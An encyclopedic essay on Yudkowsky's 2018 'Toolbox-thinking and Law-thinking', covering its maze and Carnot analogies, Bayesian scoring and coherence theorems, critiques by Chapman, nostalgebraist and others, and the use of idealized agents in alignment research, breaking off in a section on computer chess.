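# Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking: Yudkowsky's 2018 Essay and the Use of Idealized Agents in AI Alignment

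## What the 2018 essay argues

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* (2018) contrasts two attitudes to methods of reasoning. A toolbox-thinker treats methods as tools, chooses among them by context, and distrusts any claim that one standard governs them all. A law-thinker judges every method against mathematical truths about what any method can achieve, even when nobody can compute the best answer. Yudkowsky writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, and co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. The essay is dated 31 May 2018 in the archive of LessWrong, a discussion forum he started in 2009.

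Yudkowsky had already drawn this contrast in an older piece on statistics, now in the collection Read the Sequences. There he contrasted old-school statisticians, who have "tricks to throw at particular problems", with Bayesians, who look for laws. Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief and revise it by a fixed rule when they get new evidence. In 2018 he extended the contrast to reasoning in general, and he spent much of the essay explaining why the two sides keep misunderstanding each other.

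### The exchange on Twitter

Yudkowsky illustrates the misunderstanding with a Twitter conversation. In it, David Chapman, who writes the online book *Meaningness*, defined rationalism as "any claim that there is an ultimate criterion" for judging thought and action correct or optimal. To count as rationalism in his sense, a view must promise "one weird trick to correct thinking" and hold that everyone ought to think that way. Finding systematic methods useful is not enough.

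Julia Galef, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, objected to the trick. She argued that one normative model is correct in theory and that no single rule could approximate it in practice, but that people can look for collections of tricks that seem to bring them closer to it. For example, she said, taking a few more small risks is likely to raise a person's expected payoff. Chapman answered that rationality is "not one well-defined thing but a bag of tricks", each more or less useful depending on the situation.

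Toolbox-thinkers and law-thinkers barely disagree about what people should do, since both recommend a collection of tricks. Their main disagreement is over whether those tricks approximate anything.

Galef then quoted a paper's claim that people do not always reason best by consulting the normative model. This introduced a distinction that was new to Chapman, who credited it to the psychologist Jonathan Baron. *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (Baron, 2012) separates three kinds of model. A normative model is a standard for evaluating judgments, such as the true figure when someone guesses a city's population. A descriptive model explains how people actually judge, for instance that they tend to stick with the default option. A prescriptive model is a design for improvement, such as making a diversified portfolio the default retirement plan so that the same bias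 works in the employee's favour.

Baron also explains why people shouldn't treat the standard as advice. A person who works through the full normative model before each decision may lose more from the delay than they gain from the better choice, and so do worse by the model's own measure than someone who uses a rule of thumb.

Chapman thought the distinction useful and "maybe key". He suggested that the remaining disagreement might be over whether it is good to have an ideal that nobody can reach, even in principle. In the Meaningness chapter *Rationality, rationalism, and alternatives*, he ranks seven claims about rationality from weak to strong. He accepts the weakest two, that it is better to be rational than irrational and that systematic methods often work. He rejects the fifth, that some criterion defines rationality and people should conform to it as nearly as they can, and the seventh,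 that a single master method guarantees an optimal result. The "weird trick" of the tweet is the seventh claim, while Galef was defending something close to the fifth. In much of his essay, Yudkowsky tries to keep these two claims separate.

### Msr. Toolbox and Msr. Lawful

Yudkowsky turns the conversation into a dialogue in which two characters argue about statistics, and warns that he is stereotyping badly. Msr. Toolbox knows many ways of calculating p-values (the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if there is no real effect) and thinks each has good and bad uses. Msr. Toolbox considers likelihood ratios, which measure how much more probable the evidence is on one hypothesis than on another, an interesting technique with uses of its own. But Msr. Toolbox would find it very surprising if one calculation were best in every paper and every circumstance, and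 thinks anyone who claims so probably lacks practical experience.

Msr. Lawful replies that people may be unable to compute the exact Bayesian update on complex problems, but the mathematics still describes the optimal update. A large family of theorems connects departures from probability theory with self-defeating behaviour, so the choice of formalism is not arbitrary.

Yudkowsky suspects that Msr. Toolbox hears an instruction to follow one recipe, the Bayesian update, in every kind of circumstance. Msr. Toolbox cannot see what anyone would do with an "ideal" algorithm except run it. Yudkowsky allows that Msr. Lawful can make the opposite mistake. When someone offers a prudent, practical recipe and adds that it is not the one true answer, Msr. Lawful suspects a trick, in which the speaker promotes the recipe as correct and, when challenged, retreats to calling it just one tool among many.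 Yudkowsky also grants that the naive enthusiasts whom Msr. Toolbox wants to lecture exist. Many people have a One True Recipe and no argument that it is optimal given their preferences, knowledge and computing power.

### The maze

Yudkowsky uses a maze to distinguish the standard from the recipe. The smallest part of the maze is a triangle of corridors, say 3 metres from A to B, 4 from B to C, and 5 directly from A to C. Walking from A to C through B takes 7 metres. By the triangle inequality, the direct side is never longer than the other two together, whether or not the walker has heard of the theorem.

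The advice "Take the direct corridor" follows from the distances only if the walker knows which corridor is which and cares only about distance. If the direct corridor has stairs and someone in the party uses a wheelchair, the 7-metre route is better, even though the direct route is still shorter at 5 metres.

The same holds for the maze as a whole. Every maze with a way through has a shortest path, or several that tie. Someone at a junction cannot "just choose" the branch on the shortest path, because they cannot see that path. But they can keep their left hand on the wall and go on walking. This gets them out of any maze in which connected walls join the start to the exit, and they have to remember almost nothing.

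Yudkowsky then supposes that the maze's owner truthfully tells the walker that the right-hand turn here is on the shortest path. A walker who is following the left-hand rule may still be wiser to turn left, because breaking the rule once can take them to a section of wall that connects to nothing else, which they would then circle forever with a hand on it. The wisest move for a walker with these resources can therefore be off the shortest path without any contradiction.

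The shortest path is useful because it lets the walker see that there is room for improvement. Suppose the left-hand rule takes the walker 400 metres through a maze whose shortest route is 150 metres. The 250-metre gap is a reason to write a phone app that counts steps and draws a map. The app is better than the rule because it produces a shorter path, and what counts as shorter doesn't depend on how the app works. The improvement also has a limit. If the owner gives the walker a map with the shortest route marked on it, the walker can take that route, and no later invention will find a shorter one.

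Yudkowsky thinks that anyone who admits that one path can be shorter than another will find it hard to deny that some path is shortest. A determined toolbox-thinker could refuse to mention the shortest path and compare only pairs of recipes, but that would mean giving up a useful conceptual tool for ideological purity. The step from "shorter" to "shortest" is valid in a maze because only finitely many routes avoid doubling back. It isn't valid everywhere, since among positive fractions there is always a smaller one and never a smallest. The maze shows that an optimum can exist even when nobody has found it, and can be worth thinking about. The claim that reasoning has such an optimum needs separate support, which Yudkowsky takes from the mathematics of probability and choice.

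### How law-thinking goes wrong

Before he gets there he puts the toolbox-thinker's reply as strongly as he can, though he is not sure he could state it to a toolbox-thinker's satisfaction. The reply is that ideals corrupt people. Nobody can see the shortest path and everybody agrees that it is a fine thing, so people will start using the phrase as praise for whatever recipe they already have. After that come the particular failures:

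- Msr. Lawful forgets the premise that turned "shortest" into "best", and sends someone in a wheelchair down a path with a flight of stairs.
- A helicopter flies over the maze, and Msr. Lawful, whose definition of a path had no room for helicopters, cannot cope with it.
- It never occurs to Msr. Lawful to cycle around the outside, which is farther and much easier.
- Msr. Lawful assumes that mortgage-backed securities fluctuate independently on a Gaussian curve, because the mathematics is neater that way, proves that the top tranche will almost never default, and brings down the trading firm.

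In each of these examples, the theorem is sound and the problem is with an input, such as a preference, a list of the available options or, in the mortgage example, a false assumption about how the world behaves. The criticism is still serious, because people who reason from theorems tend to check the proof and not the premises.

Yudkowsky's answer begins "Well, yes, that happens some of the time". He agrees that some people need the lecture on diverse toolboxes, but says that not everyone works like that, and that a toolbox-thinker especially should consider the context before giving everybody the same lecture. He calls the two outlooks "metatools in the metatoolbox" and says a person is better off able to use either. This is a good joke and a fair debating point. He also concedes the whole list, and leaves open how often thinking in laws leads people into such mistakes, an empirical question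 that no theorem will settle.

Yudkowsky insists that a law still holds without exception when thinking about it is unhelpful. For example, a tennis match is a bad time to think about thermodynamics, but thermodynamics still applies throughout the match.

### The Carnot engine

The essay's main comparison also comes from thermodynamics. A heat engine produces work by letting heat flow from something hot to something cold. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot described an idealized cycle, and no engine working between the same two temperatures can be more efficient. The maximum efficiency depends only on those temperatures and equals 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature), both in kelvin. An engine working between a boiler at 600 kelvin and surroundings at 300 can turn at most half of the heat into work.

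Yudkowsky wants his readers to think of Bayesian updating the way an engineer can think of a perfect Carnot engine, which nobody can build but which is still useful for comparison. Some stages of the Carnot cycle are adiabatic, meaning that the gas exchanges no heat with its surroundings. A real combustion chamber leaks heat during those stages, so comparing the real engine with the ideal gives the engineer a reason to look at the insulation. Even when the comparison suggests nothing useful, the real engine still can't exceed the Carnot limit on efficiency.

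### Evidence from one toss

Similarly, no observation can justify shifting the odds by more than its likelihood ratio. For example, suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or biased to land heads 75% of the time. Someone tosses it once and it lands heads. How probable is it now that the coin is biased?

Bayes' rule gives the answer: new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio. The old odds are 1 to 1. Heads has probability 0.75 with the biased coin and 0.5 with the fair one, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5. The new odds are therefore 3 to 2 in favour of bias, a probability of 0.6.

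So far this is a recipe. It becomes a law with the claim that no other answer has a higher expected score. Take the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of whatever probability the person gave to the hypothesis that turns out true. A perfect forecast scores 0 and everything else is negative. After heads, three possible reports compare as follows:

| Reported probability of bias | Score if the coin is biased | Score if it is fair | Expected score |
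|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (ignore the toss) | −0.693 | −0.693 | −0.693 |
| 0.6 (Bayes' rule) | −0.511 | −0.916 | −0.673 |
| 0.8 (overreact) | −0.223 | −1.609 | −0.778 |

The last column weights the two cases by 0.6 and 0.4. Reporting 0.6 scores higher than both alternatives, and calculus shows that it also beats every other number. The score doesn't depend on the method behind the report. A person who reached 0.8 by hunch, by a p-value or by a botched attempt at Bayes' rule gets −0.778 in every case. This is why Yudkowsky presents the result as applying to every tool in the toolbox, including those that have nothing to do with Bayes.

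Reporting 0.6 is better only on average, and that average uses the reasoner's own prior, which here was even odds. If the coin is in fact fair, the person who ignored the toss scores better than the Bayesian, −0.693 against −0.916. Suppose an onlooker knows that nine in ten of these coins are fair. For the onlooker, the probability of bias after one head is only 1 in 7, and reporting 0.6 has an expected score of −0.858, worse than ignoring the toss. Here the comparison with Carnot is looser than it first looks, because his limit depends on two temperatures that anyone can measure, whereas the Bayesian limit depends on the reasoner's prior. The Bayesian limit shows how to update that prior but not whether the prior was any good.

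### Circular preferences

The other half of Msr. Lawful's case concerns choices. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap what they have for something they prefer. If they start with A, they will pay $1 to swap it for C, another $1 to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A, which leaves them with A again and $3 less.

Johan Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the money pump with a new professor whose preferences among three contracts run in a circle, and a dean who collects $20 at each exchange. Declining every offer would have left the professor with the same contract and $60 more. Paying is a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is at least as good in every case and better in some. This version works only on someone who does not foresee the whole series of offers, but Gustafsson constructs other sequences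 that also work on people who do.

If a person's preferences aren't circular, each outcome can be given a number, its utility, that represents how much the person wants it. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) illustrates this with fruit. Suppose an orange is worth two apples to someone and a plum is worth half an apple. A coin toss that gives them one orange on heads and three plums on tails is then worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so they should give up one apple for it.

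Probabilities that add up to more than 100% can also lead to sure losses. In the same piece, Yudkowsky imagines a person who gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. This person would trade one apple now for 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 apples on tails, because they value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. They lose 0.2 apples however the coin lands.

Yudkowsky's most elaborate example adapts a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million. Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. But the second choice is equivalent to a coin toss that leads to the first choice on one side and no prize on the other. Suppose a switch determines which gamble a person gets, and it starts at the $1 million option. Before the toss, a person with both preferences would pay a penny to move the switch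 to the $5 million option. If they win the toss, they face the first choice and would pay another penny to move the switch back, so they would have spent two cents to return it to where it started.

Coherence theorems are the general results behind such stories. As the term is used here, a coherence theorem states that, under certain assumptions, behaviour that fits no set of probabilities and utilities is a dominated strategy. *Coherence theorems*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the name more broadly and lists several. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem shows that, for someone who acts on observations, any strategy that no other dominates looks like that of a person who began with a prior and updated it by Bayes' rule. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, the person's choices maximize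 the expectation of some utility function. Two of the conditions are that the person can rank any two options and never ranks options in a circle.

Yudkowsky acknowledged in 2017 that his examples with fruit and pennies were "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not proofs. How much the actual theorems establish depends on their assumptions, which critics dispute. Even on their strongest reading, the theorems do not restrict what a person can want. Ignoring ties, there are six consistent ways to rank A, B and C, and any of them prevents the steady loss of dollars.

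### Fact before ideal

The essay ends by advising readers who dislike ideals to stop treating the laws as ideals. Once someone has defined distance, it is "just true" that a maze has a shortest path. Similarly, it is a fact about heat that no engine beats Carnot's, whether or not anyone admires Carnot's engine. Yudkowsky writes that a shallow reading of the coherence theorems is that incoherence is bad and people should avoid it. On his deeper reading, behaviour that is incoherent in one way corresponds to a dominated strategy in another. This holds for every statistical tool, whether or not the user minds dominated strategies or has the computing power to do better.

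Something is an ideal only relative to what somebody wants. The Bayesian update has the best expected score whether or not anyone cares, but only a person who wants to put more probability on the true hypothesis has a reason to treat it as a standard. Yudkowsky calls the statement about expected score "descriptive". Baron uses that word for psychological accounts of how people think, while Yudkowsky uses it for theorems, which are closer to the mathematical arguments that Baron cites in support of normative models.

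This move from ideal to fact partly answers Chapman's question about unreachable ideals, because a fact does not have to be reachable. It also gives up much of what Chapman was attacking, since a fact about expected scores doesn't oblige everyone to think in a particular way. Yudkowsky himself notes one limit. He supposes there is no deeper fact of nature behind the ideal of a happy and flourishing universe, so the move works for simpler matters of mathematics and science but not for every value a person might hold.

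LessWrong's moderators curated the essay for the forum's wider readership, and Kaj_Sotala (2020) later created a tag page for the idea, *Law-Thinking*.

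## The case for the toolbox, and the replies

### Standards nobody can meet

Chapman still doubted whether it is good to have a standard that nobody can meet, even in principle. The doubt makes more sense given what he means by "rationality" and "system". On Meaningness he treats rationality as a practical activity, not a metaphysical ideal. In *What they don't teach you at STEM school* he defines a system as, roughly, a set of concepts and rules that would fit in a printed book of less than ten kilograms and that a person could consciously follow. He allows that a human being may be an algorithm, but it would probably be too long to print and too weird to follow, so for now people have to treat their judgment about which system to use as unsystematic.

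A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested putting "human" in front of nearly everything Chapman writes. "There is no system for this" then means that no human could carry one out, even though brains somehow manage the task. On this reading, Chapman and Yudkowsky hardly conflict, because an exact Bayesian update over every possible hypothesis is not a system in Chapman's sense, and Yudkowsky never claimed it was. The commenter disliked this usage because it leaves no plain word for the standard itself. Someone else thought Chapman's default was more reasonable and wanted people who mean an impractical ideal to say so.

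Yudkowsky himself answered that a walker can use the shortest path to see how much their own route could be improved. This works well for mazes, where someone with a map can measure the difference in metres, but less well for a hard question about history or medicine, because nobody can compute the exact Bayesian answer to compare with their own.

### Choosing the hypotheses

Chapman makes a stronger argument in *How To Think Real Good* (2013), an essay on his website Meaningness that draws on his years as an AI researcher. Before applying Bayesian methods, a person must specify the hypotheses, what counts as evidence and, if there is a decision to make, the possible actions. The methods don't supply these, and once someone has them the rest is arithmetic. Chapman thinks that finding a good formulation of the problem often takes most of the effort.

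The advice to consider every hypothesis is no help, because for each grain of sand in the universe there is a hypothesis that this grain alone causes manic depression. Everyone rightly ignores these hypotheses, but from background understanding rather than by updating on evidence about each grain.

Chapman's best example comes from drug design in the early 1990s. A drug works by fitting into a slot in a protein, so its three-dimensional shape matters most. But chemists described molecules by which atoms bond to which, and their statistical predictions were poor. One academic group switched to shape but recorded it on a grid of tiny cells. A grid fine enough to capture the shape had so many cells that the statistical model fitted noise. Chapman's colleague Ajay Jain instead measured the distance from each of several fixed points to the nearest part of the molecule's surface, and this better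 description improved the predictions dramatically.

One commenter replied that Chapman was still thinking in toolbox terms, because he assumed that people on LessWrong were proposing Bayes as the main tool when they meant a law that applies to every tool. The same reply works for another of his examples, a set of programs he built with Phil Agre. The programs coped with random events and limited senses by looking up what they needed when they needed it, and their code contained no probabilities. A law about expected scores still applies to them, since it concerns a program's results and not its code.

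The reply describes Yudkowsky's claim correctly, but it would not have helped the chemists. A law-thinker can explain afterwards that Jain's description was better because it predicted better, by a measure that doesn't depend on how he thought of it, but Bayes' rule would not have led anyone to look for it.

### Probability and logic

Chapman also argues that the law covers less than its admirers suppose. *Probability theory does not extend logic*, published on Meaningness, mainly criticizes the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whose textbook presents probability as the extension of logic to uncertain matters. Chapman replies that "logic" covers two very different systems. Propositional calculus joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "not", but cannot represent their internal structure. Predicate calculus adds "for all" and "there exists", so it can express relationships among things, such as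 "every vertebrate has exactly one father". Chapman accepts that probability extends propositional calculus. Jaynes's admirers often cite Cox's theorem, which derives the rules of probability from intuitive requirements on any measure of plausibility, but Chapman points out that the theorem applies only to propositional calculus.

Chapman tests the claim with an imaginary DNA experiment. The results make it 99% probable that Arthur is Edward's father and 99% probable that Harold is. There is only a 1% chance that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. This ought to lower anyone's confidence that every vertebrate has exactly one father, but Chapman says that working out by how much is outside the scope of probability theory, because it requires reasoning from particular cases to a general statement.

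A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objected that the supposed gap between probability theory and logic is not specific to predicate calculus. In a universe with a finite list of known creatures, propositional calculus is enough, because "every" can be written as a string of "ands" and "some" as a string of "ors". The supposed gap remains even then, since you can know how much some evidence raises the probability of A without knowing how much it raises the probability of A-and-B. Probability theory therefore extends both kinds of logic equally well, in the sense Chapman had in mind. The commenter still thought "probability theory extends logic" was a misleading slogan. Another writer, ksvanhorn, defended Jaynes but agreed that probability theory does not extend predicate calculus, and had thought this too obvious to mention.

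Chapman's numbers do constrain the general statement that every vertebrate has exactly one father. There are three ways for Edward not to have two different fathers: Arthur isn't one, Harold isn't one, or they are the same individual. Each has a probability of 1%, so the chance that at least one holds is at most 3%. The general statement can be true only if at least one holds, so its probability is also at most 3%. But the step from "Edward has two fathers" to "the general statement is false" uses predicate logic, which the person doing the calculation has to supply. This supports Chapman's more modest warning that people credit probability with results that also depend on logic.

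*Probability Does Extend Logic*, a direct reply to Chapman, recommends writing that a three has probability 1/6 given I, rather than just probability 1/6, where I stands for everything already known about the die and how it is rolled. This removes an ambiguity, though somebody still has to work out what belongs in I. Logicians have also built formal systems that combine logic and probability, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* describes several, including some with quantifiers. Chapman knew of this work but complained that nobody had a general theory that let probabilities and quantifiers mix freely.

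### Beliefs nobody has connected

The blogger nostalgebraist published a long critique of Bayesianism in June 2017, almost a year before Yudkowsky's essay. Kaj_Sotala linked to it on LessWrong on 4 September 2018. A commenter there said the critique attacked a straw man and quoted Msr. Toolbox and Msr. Lawful from Yudkowsky's essay as the answer. Nostalgebraist said that this did not answer his critique.

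His main objection concerns logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. The Bayesian framework starts with a complete set of hypotheses and all the logical relations among them. Real people have considered very few of the possible hypotheses, and notice that two are related only when they happen to think of both. They have a rough sense of how plausible a statement is when someone raises it, but if they turn these impressions into numbers, the numbers will contradict logical facts they already know. They can fix each contradiction as they find it, but there will always be more.

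So a practical problem usually cannot even be written in the form the theorems require, and there is no definite answer to whether someone followed the laws. Nostalgebraist knew of no sense in which the assumptions were approximately true, or true enough for the theorems to carry over. He also rejected the idea that people should bring their problems closer to the required form. He wrote that "Solve a different problem so you can use my theorem" is not a solution, since changing the problem takes time and effort, and whether to spend them is itself a decision.

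He compared the theorems to results that assume an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no computer can. The commenter took up the comparison. No program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A machine with an oracle for that question could also determine whether any given statement of arithmetic has a proof. It would create a program that searches all possible proofs and stops if it finds one for that statement, then use the oracle to check whether the program stops. Nobody can build this machine, but the result about it is true and logicians use it. An optimality result can likewise be true and useful without being a strategy. The commenter granted that the lack of logical omniscience matters, and called it one reason Bayesianism is not a complete theory of knowledge.

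Nostalgebraist had no quarrel with that, but thought it was "damning with faint praise". Any piece of mathematics might turn out to be relevant somewhere. He asked for a specific way in which Bayes helps people who cannot apply it directly. The commenter guessed that Bayesian thinking helps with 50–80% of nontrivial questions about what to believe, and offered some cases:

- People who disagree about the prior can still end up close together. If their priors for a theory range from 10% to 90% and an experiment has a likelihood ratio of 1,000 in its favour, they finish between 99.1% and 99.99%.
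- Violations of Bayes' rule can reveal a mistake, much as a contradiction does. In the coin example, the probability of bias starts at 50% and moves to 60% after heads or 33.3% after tails. Heads has a 62.5% chance, so the average is 0.625 × 60% + 0.375 × 33.3% = 50%. Someone who expects the next toss to leave them more convinced on average has made an error somewhere, and can go looking for it.

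The diagnostic use seems the best answer to nostalgebraist, because it needs only a few beliefs at a time and no complete list of hypotheses. It won't always show which belief to change, as the commenter admitted.

Another commenter thought Bayes could handle the unnoticed relations directly, and worked through an example about the year 2100. Suppose someone gives 98% to "California will be a US state" and 98% to "the US will exist", and treats them as independent because they haven't thought about the connection. Then they notice that the first implies the second. They should delete the one impossible combination and scale up the others:

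| Combination | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The US exists and California is a state | 96.04% | 97.96% |
| The US exists and California is not a state | 1.96% | 2.00% |
| The US does not exist and California is a state | 1.96% | 0 |
| Neither | 0.04% | 0.04% |

The probability that California is a state drops to 97.96%, and the probability that the US exists rises to 99.96%. The commenter admitted that the numbers still looked fake, but expected more data to correct them.

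Nostalgebraist conceded that the procedure was possible and technically Bayesian, but denied that the "before" column had ever described anyone's beliefs. Anyone who asked whether they gave 1.96% to a state of California without a United States would notice the implication at once. He then wrote code to test longer chains. If three beliefs start at 0.7 and each implies the next, only four of the eight combinations are consistent, and the last belief is false in just one of them, so its probability rises to 0.95. With five beliefs, the last one's probability rises to 0.99, and with ten, to 0.99988. One can easily list ten statements about California and the United States that form such a chain, but nobody should become nearly certain of the last one merely by listing them.

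The commenter compared this to being fooled by someone who shows you only the coin tosses that came up heads, and argued that a good Bayesian would allow for the possibility of selected evidence. Nostalgebraist answered that this can happen without an adversary, because someone who notices logical facts in a fair order can still run into an unlucky cluster that pushes a belief to an extreme. He quoted the researcher Abram Demski, who had asked what principles people should use to choose which proofs to look at next so that they don't mislead themselves. Nostalgebraist knew of only partial answers.

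On this point his argument is the stronger one. The law about expected scores applies to updating from a prior, and nobody held the prior that the 2100 example starts from. People who are not logically omniscient need guidance on what to believe before they have finished thinking, but the standard theorems assume that they have finished.

### Are metatools still tools?

Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay also used his joke about metatools against him. One argued that metatools are tools and that choosing them by context is exactly what the essay defines as toolbox-thinking, so Yudkowsky was arguing for the toolbox while denying that he was.

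In reply, another commenter distinguished three things that "toolbox reasoning is the best way to think" could mean:

1. People shouldn't base all their daily decisions on one simple, explicit algorithm.
2. People should never think in terms of simple rules without exceptions, or only when there is little risk of mistaking the rule for such an algorithm.
3. People should rarely think in terms of such rules.

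On this reading of Yudkowsky, the first is clearly true, the second clearly false and the third very probably false. Whether the toolbox "wins" then depends on which one the phrase refers to, a question the commenter didn't think worth settling. The third is a claim about how often law-thinking is useful, and neither side offered evidence on that.

Yudkowsky also replies in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* itself, asking whether there are laws about the best way to choose a method for a given context. A law-thinker will suspect that there are, even without knowing them, and will meanwhile use whatever advice works without mistaking it for a law. Yudkowsky names no such laws for the metatoolbox, so for now their existence is a conjecture.

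Another commenter thought that Yudkowsky had missed the real objection. The commenter argued that law-thinking goes wrong when people forget that their model of the world is not the world, and so underestimate how much the two differ. Someone has to decide, for example, to treat a maze as something Euclid's geometry describes.

Another reader cited the physicist Richard Feynman's story about real mazes. In 1937 an experimenter named Young tried to train rats to go through the third door along from wherever he released them. The rats kept returning to the door where the food had been the time before. Young repainted the doors, masked the smells and covered the corridor, but the rats still found that door. They were using the sound of the floor, and he fooled them only when he laid the corridor on sand. Feynman complained that later researchers ignored Young's precautions and went on running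 rats as before.

Yudkowsky can answer that he claimed the triangle inequality only for "nearly-Euclidean" mazes, and that he had listed the false assumption about mortgages among law-thinking's failures. The objection does not refute his theorems, but a theorem about corridors is useful only after someone has found out what kind of corridor they have, which is where Young put his effort.

### What the theorems assume

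The mathematics itself rests on premises. A commenter on the 2018 essay objected to using the complete class theorem as a foundation for probability and utility, and recommended instead a theorem that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954.

The coin example shows what the complete class theorem does. Someone sees one toss and must guess whether the coin is fair or biased to land heads 75% of the time. They have four strategies, apart from guessing at random:

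| Strategy | Chance of error if biased | Chance of error if fair | Best when the prior probability of bias is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess "fair" | 100% | 0% | below 40% |
| Guess "biased" on heads, "fair" on tails | 25% | 50% | between 40% and 67% |
| Always guess "biased" | 0% | 100% | above 67% |
| Guess "fair" on heads, "biased" on tails | 75% | 50% | never |

The last strategy is dominated, because the second does better if the coin is biased and equally well if it is fair. Each of the others results from applying Bayes' rule to some prior. The theorem generalizes this pattern.

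The commenter complained that the theorem uses probability from the start, so it cannot explain why anyone should use probability. The complaint is fair, because the problem already included the 75%, the 50%, and the decision to count errors on a single numerical scale. But the theorem does add something, if only a prior over the hypotheses themselves.

Savage starts with less. *Notes on Savages Foundations of Statistics* (Mayo-Wilson, 2014) describes a set of possible states of the world, a set of consequences, and acts that assign a consequence to each state. Taking an umbrella, for example, leads to one consequence if it rains and another if it doesn't. Savage assumes that a person has preferences among acts and that these meet several conditions. He derives both probabilities and utilities from the preferences alone. *A summary of Savage's foundations for probability*, a LessWrong article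 by the same commenter, contrasts this with Cox's theorem, which assumes at the outset that plausibility is a real number, and with arguments from sure losses in betting, which seem to assume some form of expected utility already.

Yudkowsky replied that Savage would convince nobody who didn't already believe that preferences should form a complete and consistent ranking. He wrote that coherence theorems are for anyone who would "rather have more apples". The commenter could make no sense of this. If apples are all that matters, "more is better" already ranks every outcome, so it is a stronger assumption than completeness and consistency.

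It is much easier to get someone to agree that they want more apples than to accept a list of axioms. But wanting more apples already implies a complete ranking, and the argument relies on that ranking.

A commenter on LessWrong noted that some of Savage's conditions are not rules for a rational person. One requires the world to contain something like a coin that can be flipped any number of times, and it would be odd to call a person irrational because the world lacked one. Experiments had also shown that people often violate Savage's postulates, but most theorists thought this irrelevant to an argument about how people should choose. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) concluded that the argument itself relies heavily on assumptions that the experiments had refuted.

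### Preferences with gaps

In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley argued that none of the usual theorems shows that people who can't rank all their options must follow dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume a complete ranking, and do not show that lacking one leaves anyone worse off. Betting arguments restrict a person's beliefs but not their preferences. Cox's theorem isn't about dominated strategies.

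Suppose someone cannot rank a career in law against a career in music. If they were indifferent between the two, adding $1,000 to the law salary would make them prefer law, but it doesn't. Suppose they start with the law job that pays the extra $1,000. They see no reason not to swap it for music, and then no reason not to swap music for the law job without the extra money. After both swaps, they have the same job for $1,000 less.

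Thornley's remedy is never to choose an option worse than one you have already turned down. The person has given up the better-paid law job, so they refuse the worse one and keep the music career, which they do not rank below anything they have held. They avoid the dominated strategy without ever ranking law against music.

A drawback of the rule is that two people with the same tastes and the same offer may choose differently because one of them once turned down a better-paid law job. Gustafsson rules this out in his money-pump arguments by assuming that a rational choice depends only on what is still available. But people let the past affect their choices whenever they keep a promise, and it is hard to see why avoiding a loss should be a worse reason for doing so.

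The alignment researchers John Wentworth and David Lorell made a different reply, also in 2023. They treated an agent with gaps in its preferences as a committee whose members can each veto a trade. Suppose the members are Ann and Bob, and one of two offers will arrive with equal probability. The first would give Ann 3 points and take 1 from Bob, and the second would do the reverse. If they decide after the offer arrives, whoever would lose points vetoes it, and both get nothing. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each expects to gain ½ × 3 − ½ × 1 = 1 point. A committee that makes enough agreements of this kind ends up trading Ann's points against Bob's at a fixed rate, and so behaves as if it had a single utility function.

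This gives such an agent a reason to fill the gaps if it can foresee the offers and bind itself in advance. But the veto still isn't a dominated strategy, because whichever offer arrives, accepting it leaves one member worse off. The argument also assumes that Ann and Bob each maximize expected utility already, which is much of what the coherence theorems were supposed to prove.

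## Idealized agents as a method in alignment research

*Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking* never mentions artificial intelligence. Its connection to the field comes from Yudkowsky's other writing and from his readers. Kaj_Sotala's tag page groups the essay with two idealized reasoners from AI theory, Solomonoff induction and AIXI, and several later LessWrong posts on the dangers of AI link to the essay.

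Alignment researchers try to make AI systems reliably do what people want. Those working in one branch, agent foundations, seek a mathematical theory of agents, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was the organization best known for this work. Much of it concerns agents with unlimited computing power, which nobody will ever build. The reasons for studying these agents resemble Msr. Lawful's reasons for caring about a Bayesian update that nobody can compute.

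### From Poe to Deep Blue

Yudkowsky's article *Unbounded analysis* defends the method with the history of computer chess. In an 1836 essay on the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a person must be hiding inside. But he also argued that no machine could play chess, because gears can only carry out processes like arithmetic, where each step follows necessarily from the one before. In chess, he reasoned, no move follows necessarily from the last, since the opponent may do anything.

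In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine could play chess perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply to each, and so on to the end of every possible game. It would then work backwards, marking a position as a win for the player to move if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position. The search is finite because a game ends in a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move.

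Poe missed that a machine can have a reply ready for each move its opponent might make, as a smaller game shows. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. A player who faces three counters loses, because the opponent can always take whatever remains. A machine that faces four should therefore take one. Whichever move the opponent then chooses, the machine can take the rest.

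No real computer could finish this search for chess, and Shannon went on to methods that needed less computation, such as stopping partway and counting the pieces. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov only in 1997, after several more insights. One was alpha-beta pruning, which abandons a move as soon as a single reply shows it to be worse than a move already examined.

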